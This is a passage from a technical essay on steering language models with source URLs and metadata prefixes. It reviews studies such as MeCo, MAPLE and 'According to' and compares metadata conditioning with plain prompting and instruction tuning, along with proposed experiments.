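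New paths may be the easier case for a model trained on full URLs, as CTRL and the EPFL model were. A full URL usually belongs to a single page, so nearly every URL in training is new to the model. It has to learn from the parts of URLs because recalling whole ones wouldn't help. The main MeCo model was trained on domain names alone, so a path would be an unfamiliar kind of input, and copying CTRL's examples might not work.

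### Replacing the names with random strings

Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with its own random string, such as 7dsjuj3a-olp0. All pages from English Wikipedia therefore still had the same label, but nothing in it suggested an encyclopedia. The 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% across ten tasks, the same as with real domain names.

They conclude that metadata mainly helps training by grouping documents from the same source. This seems right, though the match is less exact than it looks. Scores on single benchmarks fell 2.0 points on ARC-Easy and rose 2.2 on Social IQA. If the standard error of a difference between two models' averages is about 0.5 points, as Wang's rule implies for these benchmarks, then random strings could have lowered or raised the average by up to a point without the test detecting it.

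The words in a URL may still matter for steering. The test was run after the cooldown with no URL in the prompt, so it measured how the labels had affected training, not how the model responds to a URL. In the formula above, random strings set every $r_w$ to 1 but leave $r_{\text{site}}$ intact, so someone with the list of strings could presumably still steer the model by using Wikipedia's. But an invented quiz site has no string on the list, and a newly made-up string would be associated with nothing, so the model should have no way of responding sensibly to the site.

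That makes the random-string model a useful comparison that nobody has reported using. One could test both models with a known site and an invented one:

| Label in the prompt | Model trained on real names | Model trained on random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Known site (its name or its string) | recall and reading | recall only |
| Invented site (a name or a new string) | reading only | neither |

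The bottom row would isolate the effect of interpreting the name by comparing how much invented names change the answers of the model trained on real names with how much new random strings change the answers of the model trained on random strings. If the invented names had no greater effect, the gains from invented quiz sites would be due to chance or to the mere presence of a URL line.

Whether a prefix helps training also doesn't show whether it can steer outputs. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues found that, under guidance, topic and format labels raised GPT-4o's grades more than URLs did but did not speed up training. Random strings may do the opposite, helping training while being nearly useless for steering.

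### How specific the label has to be

Gao and colleagues varied how much of the URL the labels contained. The models in this table all have 1.6 billion parameters, and their scores are five-shot averages over ten benchmarks, with no URL in the prompt.

| Label during training | Example | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | | 55.7% |
| Ending only | org | 56.2% |
| Most frequent 2% of domains, others "unknown" | en.wikipedia.org or unknown | 56.3% |
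| Most frequent 0.2% of domains, others "unknown" | en.wikipedia.org or unknown | 56.4% |
| Topic written by a language model | Technology leader biography | 56.6% |
| Domain name (MeCo) | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7% |
| Full URL | en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates | 56.8% |

They infer from the two "unknown" rows that rare domains contribute to the benefit as well as common ones. The order of those rows doesn't fit this explanation well, because naming the top 2% of domains labels 65% of the data, compared with 42% for the top 0.2%, yet brought no improvement. Perhaps grouping many unrelated sites under the single word "unknown" does some harm. But the two rows differ by only a tenth of a point, so their order may not be meaningful.

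*Beyond URLs* offers better evidence on the same point. Fan and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with coarse and fine versions of two other labels, one for quality and one for topic and format. Standard pretraining averaged 46.7% on nine tasks. Models trained with a quality score of 3, 4 or 5 averaged 46.6%, and those trained with a score from 25 to 50 averaged 47.3%. Topic and format labels from the fixed list gave 46.7%, and open-ended ones written by a language model gave 47.3%. They conclude that metadata speeds up training only when it is fine-grained, which would explain why "org" helped the Princeton model less than a domain name did.

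Something besides a label's specificity must help, because the model trained with five meaningless tokens averaged 47.1%, more than the models with either coarse label. The baseline score is also less certain than the others, because the researchers averaged three runs for each label that beat standard pretraining but apparently ran the standard model only once.

More specific labels have a drawback for steering because fewer training documents share each one, and the model must rely more on the wording of any new label a user supplies. None of these experiments tested this, since the prompts again had no label.

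### What an invented URL is evidence of

An invented URL such as www.factquizmaster.com only indicates that the page comes from a site with a name like that. Some such sites are careful, while others have little content and are built around advertising. The model's prediction should reflect the mixture in its training data, even though the user probably has a reliable quiz site in mind. This may be one reason why the invented names raised accuracy so little.

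Castillo and colleagues ran into a similar problem with their 3-billion-parameter model, which is controlled through 844 features with written descriptions. They wanted to turn a one-sentence request into settings for these features. When they chose features whose descriptions resembled the request, the resulting settings had a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to settings fitted on labelled text, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. A learned correction raised this to 0.41 on concepts it had not been fitted on. A feature's description was therefore a poor guide to its effect. URL-conditioned models may do better because they learn from the names directly and don't need a separate program to match descriptions.

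Another, more theoretical worry is that a capable model might treat an invented source as invented. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* proposes steering a model by putting manufactured documents at the start of the prompt. For example, to get text from a world in which everyone cooperates on AI alignment, one would write fake press statements, news articles and research papers about that cooperation. An invented URL is a very short version of such a document.

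*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses how this can go wrong. If the prompt describes something very unlikely, the best explanation may be that somebody made it up to get a response. In the notation used earlier,

$$\frac{p(\text{staged} \mid c)}{p(\text{genuine} \mid c)} = \frac{p(\text{staged})}{p(\text{genuine})} \times \frac{p(c \mid \text{staged})}{p(c \mid \text{genuine})}$$

The last factor grows as the context $c$ becomes less likely to occur naturally. A model that gives "staged" the higher probability might continue with a parody or more of the prompt instead of the page the user wanted.

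*Conditioning Predictive Models* also recommends URLs and dates as a partial remedy, calling such metadata helpful but not "bulletproof". If every training document has a genuine URL and date, a user who specifies a post on a particular forum in a future year is less likely to get a present-day post that claims to be from the future. Developers should keep false labels out of the training data so that the model learns that labels are reliable. False labels in prompts should then be harmless if the model has learned to predict only what its training data would contain, but they could still cause problems if it has learned to predict any text that looks similar, including prompts.

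The evidence for such suspicion is weak. In an informal test, text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, even if it had accepted them with earlier dates. But it sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 and accepted the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. The model had also been trained to follow instructions, and as far as is known, its developers hadn't put source labels on its pretraining documents.

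For the small URL-conditioned models, both factors in the formula should favor "genuine". Their training labels were real, and unfamiliar domains were common, so an invented quiz site is an ordinary input. A CNN address dated 2090 would be much stranger, as would a trusted site's name above text that the site would never publish.

### Tests that would separate recall from reading

Testing a few more kinds of domain would show much more about how the model uses them:

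| Domain in the prompt | Prediction if the model only recalls sites | Prediction if it only reads names |
|---|---|---|
| www.zqvotrel.com, a nonsense name | no effect | no effect |
| www.factquizmaster.com, an invented name | no effect | more like a quiz |
| www.fool.com, a known site with a misleading name | investment advice | jokes |
| en.wikipedla.org, a near-miss spelling | no effect | somewhat like an encyclopedia, if "wiki" survives as a token |

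The nonsense name is the most important control. If it changed the output as much as an invented quiz site did, the effect would come from the presence of a URL line rather than the words in it. Testers would need several names of each kind, because any one name may contain a fragment that the model associates with something.

They could also find out which known source an invented URL resembles most. Keskar and colleagues describe a way to trace a text $x$ to a likely source $c$:

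$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\, p(c)$$

The CTRL paper gave every source the same starting probability $p(c)$ and ranked the sources by how probable each made the text. A tester could generate pages under www.factquizmaster.com and rank known domains in the same way. If content farms ranked highest, the name would be a bad choice for raising accuracy. The ranking needs long texts because small edits to short ones can change it. For CTRL, removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie." changed the top source from a forum for unpopular opinions to one for simple explanations.

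A larger test would use domains that were absent from training. Take real pages from such sites and compare how well the model predicts each page after its own domain name and after the name of another site in the set:

$$G = \text{average of } \left[\log p(x \mid c_{\text{own}}) - \log p(x \mid c_{\text{other}})\right]$$

Recall can't contribute to $G$ for these sites, so a positive value would have to come from reading. Dividing that value by the one for comparable sites in the training data would give the share of the effect that carries over to unfamiliar domains. The test wouldn't require training a new model, because Gao and colleagues have released theirs, and websites launched since their corpus was collected could supply the pages. The test would also quantify Castillo and colleagues' claim that earlier conditioning methods steer only within restricted domains.

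## Compared with plain prompting

Plain prompting needs no special pretraining. A user puts the URL before a standard model's prompt or names the source in a sentence. For an invented URL, this might have much the same effect as using a specially pretrained model, because such a URL can steer a model only through the words in it, which a standard model can also process.

### Giving both models the same prefix

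Measuring what the training adds takes four scores. A model trained with source prefixes and a standard model each take the test with the prefix and without it:

$$\text{extra steering} = (s_{\text{trained, URL}} - s_{\text{trained, none}}) - (s_{\text{standard, URL}} - s_{\text{standard, none}})$$

Gao and colleagues report all four scores for their ten benchmarks, but they emphasize the 1.5-point gap between the MeCo model with URLs and the standard model without them. One point of that gap remains when neither model gets a URL, so that point isn't steering. By the formula, the training added 0.4 points of steering, which could easily be chance.

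Comparing a prompted, specially trained model with an unprompted standard model is more misleading when standard models respond well to prompts. Suppose the two models score the same without a prompt, and telling them which country a question is about raises the standard model's score by ten points and the trained model's by eleven. The comparison would show an eleven-point gain, although the training contributed only one point of it.

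### The same question in two countries

The best-controlled comparison so far concerns facts that differ between countries. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models from scratch on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news. For some models, every article began with its URL, country and continent. They trained the others on the same kind of text without these lines, keeping the architecture, optimizer and amount of training the same.

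The group also built LocalNewsQA, a benchmark that includes 1,700 ambiguous questions such as "Which agency releases census numbers?", whose right answer depends on a country the question doesn't name. Each question comes with a second country where the answer is different. GPT-5.4 wrote the candidate questions, and software checked the answers against web pages. Three people reviewed a sample of 50 ambiguous questions, and the majority accepted 46.

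Each model gets every question twice, once with each country's details in front. Call the countries $A$ and $B$ and their correct answers $a$ and $b$. The model's score $s$ for an answer is its log-probability, adjusted for length. A pair counts as a switch if

$$s(a \mid A) > s(b \mid A) \quad \text{and} \quad s(b \mid B) > s(a \mid B)$$

Without the country's details, the two prompts are identical and no model can switch. With them, the share of pairs in which the models switched was as follows:

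| Model size | Trained without URL, country and continent | Trained with them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.04% | 7.78% | 1.74 points |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.36% | 24.13% | 2.77 points |

Most of the switching came from the prompt alone. The standard models switched 78% as often as the specially trained ones at 1 billion parameters, and 89% as often at 3 billion. Mukherjee and colleagues stress that the benefit of training grows with model size. It does grow in percentage points, but it shrinks from 29% to 13% relative to what the prompt achieves alone.

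The benefit is also close to the smallest that 1,700 questions can detect. If the two models' results were independent, the standard errors of the differences would be about 0.9 and 1.4 points, so each difference is about twice its standard error. The models answered the same questions, which probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise. But each model comes from a single training run, and a second run might have given a different difference. I still think there is probably a small real benefit, because it appears at both model sizes.

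The study does not report how many pairs a model switched the wrong way round. That count would help show how many of the correct switches were due to chance, because almost any change to a prompt will reverse a few close decisions, and some of those reversals will be correct by accident. On a stricter measure, which requires the model to pick the right answer for both countries from four options, the trained 3-billion-parameter model succeeded in only 8.8% of pairs.

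Mukherjee and colleagues also report that accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose by 6.7 points at 1 billion parameters and 9.2 points at 3 billion. These gains combine the effects of the training and the prompt, because they compare a trained model that has the country's details with a standard model that doesn't. They are therefore not directly comparable with the differences in switching, which look much smaller. The same combined comparison for switching gives 8.2 and 25.1 points, nearly all of it due to the prompt at the larger size. Separating the two effects on accuracy would require testing the standard models with the details in front.

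Qwen2.5-3B, a ready-made base model with about 3 billion parameters, switched in 25.3% of pairs with the same kind of prompt, against 25.1% for the trained MAPLE model. Qwen's developers trained it on far more text, so this comparison isn't a fair test of training with metadata, but it is useful for choosing a model. The other ready-made base models switched in 2.3% to 22.4% of pairs, and larger models didn't always switch more often. Qwen3.5 switched in 22.4% of pairs with 2 billion parameters and in 3.6% with 4 billion. These erratic results suggest that the prompt's wording suited some models better than others.

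### What the prompts contained

The URL was only one of several clues in the test prompts. For a question about Sri Lanka, the larger model's prompt included the invented address www.globalfactcheck.org/lk, the country's name and code, the continent, and the title "Facts about Sri Lanka". It also included the instruction "Answer for Sri Lanka, not a different country." The standard model could follow that instruction even if it had learned nothing about source URLs.

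The address also put the country code in the path, where only 8.5% of URLs in the training data had one. Far more of them, 35.4%, had a country ending such as ".lk" on the domain. A real Sri Lankan news domain might therefore have given the trained model more of an advantage.

The prompt wording also differed between the two model sizes. The smaller model's prompt included the sentence "This question is about Sri Lanka", gave the country field as "lk" instead of the full name, and put letters before the answer options. Some of the increase from 6% to 21% in the standard models may therefore come from a better prompt rather than a larger model.

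Predicting ordinary news text gives almost the opposite result. Mukherjee and colleagues trained another matched pair of models, with 1 billion parameters and a different architecture, and measured their perplexity on 1,000 unseen articles. Lower is better:

| Training | Article with URL, country and continent | Article alone |
|---|---|---|
| With the three fields | 9.33 | 10.45 |
| Without them | 9.85 | 9.97 |

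Adding the fields lowered the standard model's perplexity by 0.12. When both models had the fields, the trained model's perplexity was another 0.52 lower. Training therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the total improvement here, compared with between a tenth and a quarter in the switching test.

The difference may be due to the plain sentence in the quiz prompts, which gave both models an instruction in English in addition to the fields. The articles opened with just the fields, which only the trained model had learned to use. Perplexity also depends on everything in an article, including the outlet's style and favorite subjects, so the difference may instead arise because a URL indicates more of that than a country's name does. Removing the sentence from the quiz prompts would help decide between these explanations.

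The table also shows that the trained model was worse than the standard one without the fields, at 10.45 against 9.97. Mukherjee and colleagues describe no cooldown, so this looks like the dependence on labels that Gao and colleagues found when they skipped the cooldown.

### Which field carries the information

Mukherjee and colleagues trained five more 1-billion-parameter models on different combinations of the three fields (URL, country and continent). The model trained with only the URL had nearly the same perplexity as the model trained with all three. Country or continent alone helped less, and adding either to the URL changed little. About 43% of the URLs contained a country code somewhere, which partly explains why the country field added so little.

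They conclude that the URL carries most of the geographic signal. The perplexity scores don't quite establish that, because a URL also identifies the newspaper, and knowing the newspaper helps predict its text whether or not the country matters. They didn't report switching rates for these five models.

One small test varied the country through the URL alone. It used six prompts whose likely continuations differ between the United States and Britain, such as "quarterback" or "striker" after a mention of football. With the URL, the expected word ranked 64th on average among the model's predictions, compared with 201st for a model trained and tested without metadata. But the second model did not receive the URL, so this comparison is unfair too, and it covers only six prompts.

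Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether a label could make up for missing knowledge. They trained models on articles from three of the four continents and tested them on articles from the fourth. Leaving out a continent raised perplexity on its articles, with or without metadata. A label such as "Africa" can help a model choose among facts it has learned, but it can't supply facts missing from the training text. The same limit presumably applies to an invented URL for an obscure subject.

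Castillo and colleagues report a stronger result for training, using a model they built with a separate control channel. They report that the 3-billion-parameter version steers more strongly than prompting does on comparable open models. In their more detailed account, it clearly beat a tuned version of Pythia, an older model, but its steering was only "competitive" with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. A 400-million-parameter version beat a baseline matched in size and training recipe, which is better evidence that the design itself helps. Their control signals are much more detailed than a URL, so these results are weak evidence of how a URL would compare with a prompt.

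### "According to Wikipedia"

Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) introduced the natural-language counterpart of a source prefix in *According to*. They appended sentences such as "Answer according to Wikipedia." to questions for existing models, aiming to make the models repeat more of the reliable text they had memorized.

To measure this, they checked how much of an answer $Y$ appeared word for word in a collection of text $C$:

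$$\text{QUIP}(Y; C) = \frac{\text{number of 25-character strings in } Y \text{ that occur in } C}{\text{number of 25-character strings in } Y}$$

Twenty-five characters is about five words. An answer of 100 characters contains 76 overlapping strings of that length. If the model copied an unbroken stretch of 60 characters and nothing else matched, 36 of the 76 strings would count, giving a score of 47%. The measure is strict because changing one letter in the middle of a copied passage stops 25 strings from matching. For comparison, Wikipedia pages scored 99.9% against Wikipedia, and random documents from a mixed collection scored 17.0%.

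These are some of the results for ChatGPT. Natural Questions consists of factual questions, and ELI5 asks for longer explanations:

| Added after the question | Natural Questions: overlap with Wikipedia | Natural Questions: correct | ELI5: overlap with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.8% | 32.9% | 24.1% |
| "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 34.3% | 34.8% | 26.5% |
| An instruction to use only information attributable to Wikipedia | 37.0% | 33.9% | 28.0% |
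| An instruction to go to www.wikipedia.org and find direct quotes | 32.9% | 31.7% | 25.8% |
| An instruction to use information from Reddit | 26.5% | 31.6% | 21.9% |

The Reddit row is the important control because it adds a sentence about a different source. That sentence lowered the overlap, so the effect came from the source named rather than the extra words. Putting Wikipedia's address in the instruction worked less well than the best-performing sentence, but that version also asked for quotations, which may have changed the answers in other ways.

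Weller and colleagues then tried their best sentence on five other models, including GPT-4 and FLAN-T5 XXL. The overlap rose by between 5% and 105% of its original value. Naming other sources also raised it. With PubMed, a database of medical research, it rose from 54.1% to 59.6% on one set of questions, and with the US tax code it rose from 4.4% to 13.3% on tax cases.

Accuracy changed much less. On Natural Questions, ChatGPT gained one to two points from the two better sentences, and on TriviaQA it lost 1.2 points with the sentence that produced the most overlap. Answers that copied more did tend to contain fewer fabrications. A manual check found fabrications in 20% of 50 answers with an overlap below 25%, compared with 6% of those above 75%. But the copying may not be the cause, because answers to easy questions about famous subjects may be both easier to copy and more often right. When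 asked to complete Smokey Bear's slogan about what "only you" can do, GPT-J answered "remember" instead of "prevent forest fires", even with the Wikipedia sentence.

These models are old, but the experiment still shows which kinds of model the sentence helps. The sentence did not help small models or an 11-billion-parameter T5 model without instruction tuning, but it did help an instruction-tuned version of the same T5 model. The URL-conditioned models from Princeton and EPFL are not instruction-tuned and are mostly smaller, so a sentence might help them little even where a URL works.

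A model can also be trained to increase the overlap. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) describes a method in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, software ranks them by overlap, and further training moves the model toward the higher-ranked answers. As with URLs, the user no longer relies on a prompt alone, but someone has to choose the source before training.

### Naming sources to newer models

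More recent work has mostly asked which source a model believes when two disagree. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact concerning a fictional person, place or organization. They measured how far the probability of an answer moved when they attributed the tables to sources:

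$$\text{preference} = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables alone})$$

All 13 models favored information with a source over information without one. Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations.

Every source in this test was fictional, such as the civil registry of an invented town. The models can't have recalled anything those sources published, so they must have responded to the kind of source each name suggested. This is good evidence that ordinary models can infer the kind of source from an unfamiliar name, as URL-conditioned models seem to do with invented domains. But the test measured which claim a model accepts, not whether it writes like a civil registry.

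A sentence can also state how reliable a source is with a specific figure, which a domain name can't do. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), the prompts attributed a false claim to a source and gave that source's record, such as the percentage of earlier questions it had answered correctly. The models followed the false claim more often as the stated record improved.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) finds that models' preferences among sources change with context, and vary more for news outlets than for publication venues or shopping sites. A sentence naming a source may therefore work for medical questions but do little for sports questions.

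Naming a source in a plain prompt can also leave a false citation in the answer. In an example from *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies* (2026), the prompt included the claim that, according to the World Health Organization, Led Zeppelin were a baseball team. The model corrected the claim but kept the source, answering that according to the World Health Organization they were a rock band. A URL on its own line is less likely to cause this, because it isn't part of a sentence the model might repeat.

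### When a URL is the better choice

Plain prompting is more practical for most people because steering with source URLs requires a specially trained model. Anyone can put a sentence into a chat model's prompt, but the models known to read source URLs well are mainly small research models. The MAPLE results suggest that a user who only wants answers for a particular country would do almost as well by asking in plain words.

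A URL makes more sense for someone who already has a URL-conditioned base model and wants text that resembles a given site. Few encyclopedia articles begin with a request to write like an encyclopedia, so such a request might lead a base model to produce a forum thread or a writing exercise. With a domain name placed before it, the document can start as a real page would.

A URL is also shorter than a written instruction, though saving a dozen words hardly matters unless the user is generating text in bulk. Precision matters more, and either method can be more precise, depending on what the user wants. The URL guardian.ng identifies a Nigerian newspaper that a model might confuse with the British *Guardian* if the prompt gave only the name. But the URL conveys the newspaper's country, subjects and style together. A user who wants Nigerian facts in the style of a school textbook can ask for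 that in a sentence, but would struggle to find a URL that means the same thing.

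## Compared with instruction tuning

A source prefix makes a model write more like a page that could exist on the web. Instruction tuning trains the model to carry out requests, including ones that no web page has answered. Either method can work when a user wants a kind of text found on the web, but a URL can't specify most of what people ask chat models to do.

Both methods use next-token prediction. For a request $r$ and a good response $y$ of $m$ tokens, the usual tuning loss is

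$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, r)$$

Instruction tuning uses the same loss as MeCo, with a request in place of the URL and a response in place of the document. A URL shows where a document came from, so the model learns which texts tend to appear there. A request instead describes what the response has to do, and with enough varied examples, the model can learn to carry out requests it has never seen.

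### A request that a URL can express and one that it can't

Suppose a user wants an explanation of vaccines in the tone of an encyclopedia. With a URL-conditioned base model, the user can put en.wikipedia.org before the text and begin it with "A vaccine is". The user can also ask an instruction-tuned model for an explanation in that tone. Either method may work, because both models have trained on many encyclopedia articles.

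Now suppose the user wants an answer in three sentences that cites no names. No well-known site publishes only such answers, so there is no obvious URL to use. Call the set of texts that meet the requirement $A$. If the URL $c$ only changes how much each source $f$ contributes, then

$$p(A \mid c) = \sum_f p(A \mid f)\, p(f \mid c) \le \max_f p(A \mid f)$$

If 4% of texts from the most suitable source meet the requirement (an invented figure), no URL can raise the share of outputs that meet it above 4%, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged. The user would need about 25 attempts on average to get one that does.

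There are ways around this limit. An invented domain name such as www.threesentenceanswers.com might lead a model to write short texts, and guidance can make a text more typical of a site than its real pages are. But it is hard to think of a domain name that would make a model leave out names. With an instruction-tuned model, the user can ask for either directly, though the model may still miscount its sentences.

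Higuchi and colleagues point out that written instructions alone often produce ambiguous or inconsistent output, and they describe training with metadata as a complement. A user might put a URL before the prompt to set the tone and add a sentence to set the length, which requires a model that responds to both.

### Scores or instructions in the pretraining data

*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2023) labelled pretraining text by its toxicity in two ways. Its models had no instruction tuning, so the work is now mostly of historical interest, but it compared a metadata label with a sentence that carried the same information.

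The group split its corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. Samples that scored below 0.1 counted as clean, those that scored 0.5 or more counted as toxic, and those in between got no label. In the first design, the group put the line "toxicity: 0.1" or "toxicity: 0.5" before some of the clean and toxic samples. The second design used sentences such as "This is a non-toxic post." The paper lists three wordings for clean text and three for toxic text, but two of the toxic ones are identical.

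For the main comparison, the researchers trained models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, using datasets of 96 million and 150 million samples for each size. They tested the models on about 100,000 prompts from a public collection, generated 25 short continuations per prompt, and measured the toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. It was 0.35 to 0.37 for models trained without labels. Putting the clean label before the prompt reduced it by an average of 54% when the labels were scores and 61% when they were instructions. For an 8.3-billion-parameter model trained with instructions, the reduction was 69.5%.

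These results suggest that instructions work better than scores, but the two designs also differed in how often they used the label. The group put scores on 50% of the clean samples and instructions on 90%. It also trained models with instructions on 50%, which allows a fairer comparison. The table shows how much each design reduced the toxicity probability when the prompt had the clean label:

| Parameters and training samples | Scores on 50% of clean samples | Instructions on 50% | Instructions on 90% |
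|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million, 96 million samples | 49.8% | 54.6% | 59.3% |
| 357 million, 150 million samples | 51.2% | 48.2% | 59.7% |
| 1.3 billion, 96 million samples | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.7% |
| 1.3 billion, 150 million samples | 57.4% | 58.4% | 63.5% |
| Average | 54.1% | 55.7% | 61.3% |

With equal coverage, the advantage of instructions shrinks from about seven points to less than two, and it reverses in one of the four rows. The group also trained the smallest model with scores on 90% of the clean samples, and the cut was 59.9%, slightly more than with instructions. So most of the apparent advantage of instructions came from labelling more text.

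This makes sense because the model didn't need to understand the sentences. A handful of fixed wordings can work as labels, just as a number or a domain name can. Prabhumoye and colleagues don't report trying a differently worded request, which would have tested whether the model had learned to follow instructions about toxicity.

More precise scores worked worse. Exact values such as 0.67 lowered the toxicity probability by 7%, versus 36% in the same comparison when the group used only 0.1 and 0.5. Perhaps each exact value was too rare for the model to learn what it meant.

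Unlike the MeCo toxicity test, this one used prompts, so it shows that a label at the front can make continuations of a given text less toxic. Without the label, the models trained with instructions reduced the toxicity probability by about 8%, less than the 17% from replacing toxic training samples with clean ones. Perspective API both assigned the labels and graded the output, which probably favors the labelled models somewhat.

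The paper also compares its labels with training done after pretraining. A 2022 method has a finished model write non-toxic text, then trains it further on that text. With 357 million parameters and the same corpus, this method cut the toxicity probability by 38%, while pretraining with instructions cut it by 60%. But the two studies had different baseline scores, and the classifier may have changed between them. This also isn't a comparison with instruction tuning, because the later training taught the model to write non-toxic text, not to follow requests.

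### Whether URL steering survives tuning

Gao and colleagues did not test whether URL steering survives instruction tuning, but MeCo's cooldown gives some reason to expect that it would. The model still responded to URLs after the cooldown, and instruction-tuning sets are often smaller than the 16 billion tokens the cooldown used. However, the cooldown used the same mixture of web pages as earlier training, so it was unlikely to erase what the model had learned about how sites differ. Instruction tuning might erase more of this, because its data is mostly written in the voice of an assistant, whatever the subject.

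In the averaging account, the assistant becomes one more source, and the markers that open a chat message are very strong evidence for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a URL favors an encyclopedia over the assistant by 50 to 1, and the chat markers favor the assistant by 10,000 to 1. The combined odds are 200 to 1 for the assistant, so the URL barely affects the tone. But tuning also trains a model to use whatever the user's message contains, so the model might take a URL as a hint about what the user wants.

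The MAPLE models were trained on news with the URL, country and continent, and their chat versions come closest to a test of this comparison. Mukherjee and colleagues tuned them on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses, using LoRA. This method leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a smaller set of added ones, about 161 million for the 1-billion-parameter model.

The tuning prompts also included metadata. Each Alpaca example got one of ten invented domains, such as www.factquizmaster.com, along with a country and a continent. The result therefore can't show whether steering survives ordinary tuning, where prompts have no such fields. The country was also unrelated to the right response, so this tuning may have trained the models to ignore it.

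They then repeated the test in which a model should switch its answer when the country in the prompt changes. They gave the same kind of prompt to ready-made models before and after their developers' own instruction tuning:

| Model | Base version switched | Tuned version switched |
|---|---|---|
| MAPLE, 1 billion parameters | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| MAPLE, 3 billion parameters | 25.1% | 13.6% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 7.4% | 9.2% |
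| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 16.2% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22.4% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2.3% | 9.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.3% | 23.2% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 16.2% | 18.5% |

The larger MAPLE model lost nearly half of its switching after tuning. Some of that loss may come from the test prompt. According to the paper, the chat models got the same prompts as the base models, but the chat prompt shown in the paper lacks the sentence telling the model to answer for the given country. Tuning did not reduce the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy lead over a model without metadata on the ambiguous questions, which was 9.2 points for the base versions and 10.1 points for the tuned ones.

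The chat results show that a model trained with metadata can still respond to it after light tuning that keeps the same fields. They can't show how much the metadata in pretraining still contributed, because Mukherjee and colleagues don't report switching for a tuned standard model that gets the country's details in its prompt.

Instruction tuning had no consistent effect among the ten ready-made models. Switching rose in five and fell in five, though three of the decreases were smaller than one point. The average rose from 11.0% to 14.9%, mostly because of large increases in two models. Instruction tuning evidently doesn't prevent a model from using source and country details in a prompt. But these models may have responded only to the country's name, so the results are weak evidence of how the URL line affects them.

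### A large model whose steering nobody has reported testing

*Step 3.5 Flash* shows that a developer can put metadata before the pretraining text of a very large model and still produce a capable chat model. The metadata string gives the content type, such as "Code", "Book", "Paper" or "Web", and the language, such as "EN" or "ZH". In principle, a user could change one word to switch from a paper to a web page, or from English to Chinese.

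The developers do not mention a cooldown when they describe the metadata. After pretraining, they tuned the model on 871,000 examples (7.23 billion tokens) and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

The *Step 3.5 Flash* report tests the finished model on reasoning, coding, tool use, general chat and long documents. It doesn't test whether the metadata string still steers the model after this training, and the model's high scores don't measure that. The report also doesn't print a complete example of the string. A tester could try to get one by letting the model generate from an empty input, since it was once trained to write these strings, though later training may have removed that tendency.

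### How chat models respond to names and addresses

Ordinary chat models associate web addresses with sources. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* asked 12 models which of two news stories had higher journalistic standards, when the stories had the same meaning but different outlets attached. Many models ranked the outlets similarly whether the label was a name or a web address.

The match was weaker when an address did not resemble the source's name. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it was identified by name, but 51% when it was identified by its social media address, x.com/apfactcheck. Tuning also seems to affect these associations. Two models built on Llama-3.1-8B, one tuned by Llama's developer and the other trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, had markedly different preferences.

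It is less clear whether a written instruction can cancel the effect of a source. In the same study, telling models to disregard their source preferences had little effect. However, *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) measured how far the outlet overrode an article's content in models that process both images and text, and an instruction to weigh only the article's evidence and ignore the outlet reduced this measure by 89%. The studies used different models and tasks, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

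Both studies measure how much a model trusts or prefers a source. A chat model could trust nytimes.com and still answer in its usual assistant voice. The T5 results with "according to Wikipedia" are better evidence about copying a source. Only the tuned version copied more, which suggests that tuning helps a model follow a sentence about a source, but the results don't show what a bare URL would do.

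### The missing head-to-head test

Nobody appears to have published a test of URL steering against an instruction-tuned model of the same size. Castillo and colleagues compared their model with tuned models, but they control theirs through a separate channel instead of a URL.

A good test would start with two models that differ only in whether their pretraining text had URLs, such as Princeton's 1.6-billion-parameter pair. Researchers would tune a copy of each on the same requests and responses, with no URLs in the tuning data, and keep the untuned versions. They would then give all four models each prompt alone, with a URL, with a written request, and with both.

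The direct comparison would give the untuned URL-conditioned model a URL and the tuned standard model a written request. Some prompts should call for an encyclopedia's tone, others for three sentences without names, and others for both. Readers who don't know how a text was produced could judge its tone, and software could count the sentences and look for names.

The same data would show how much URL steering survives. If $s$ is the share of texts with the intended tone, the surviving fraction is

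$$R = \frac{s_{\text{tuned, URL}} - s_{\text{tuned, none}}}{s_{\text{untuned, URL}} - s_{\text{untuned, none}}}$$

A value near 1 would mean that tuning left the steering intact, and a value near 0 would mean that tuning removed it. Testers should also compare the numerator with the same difference for the tuned standard model, which might use a URL as a hint even without special pretraining. They should try the URL both inside the user's message and before the chat markers, because putting it at the very front would match pretraining more closely.

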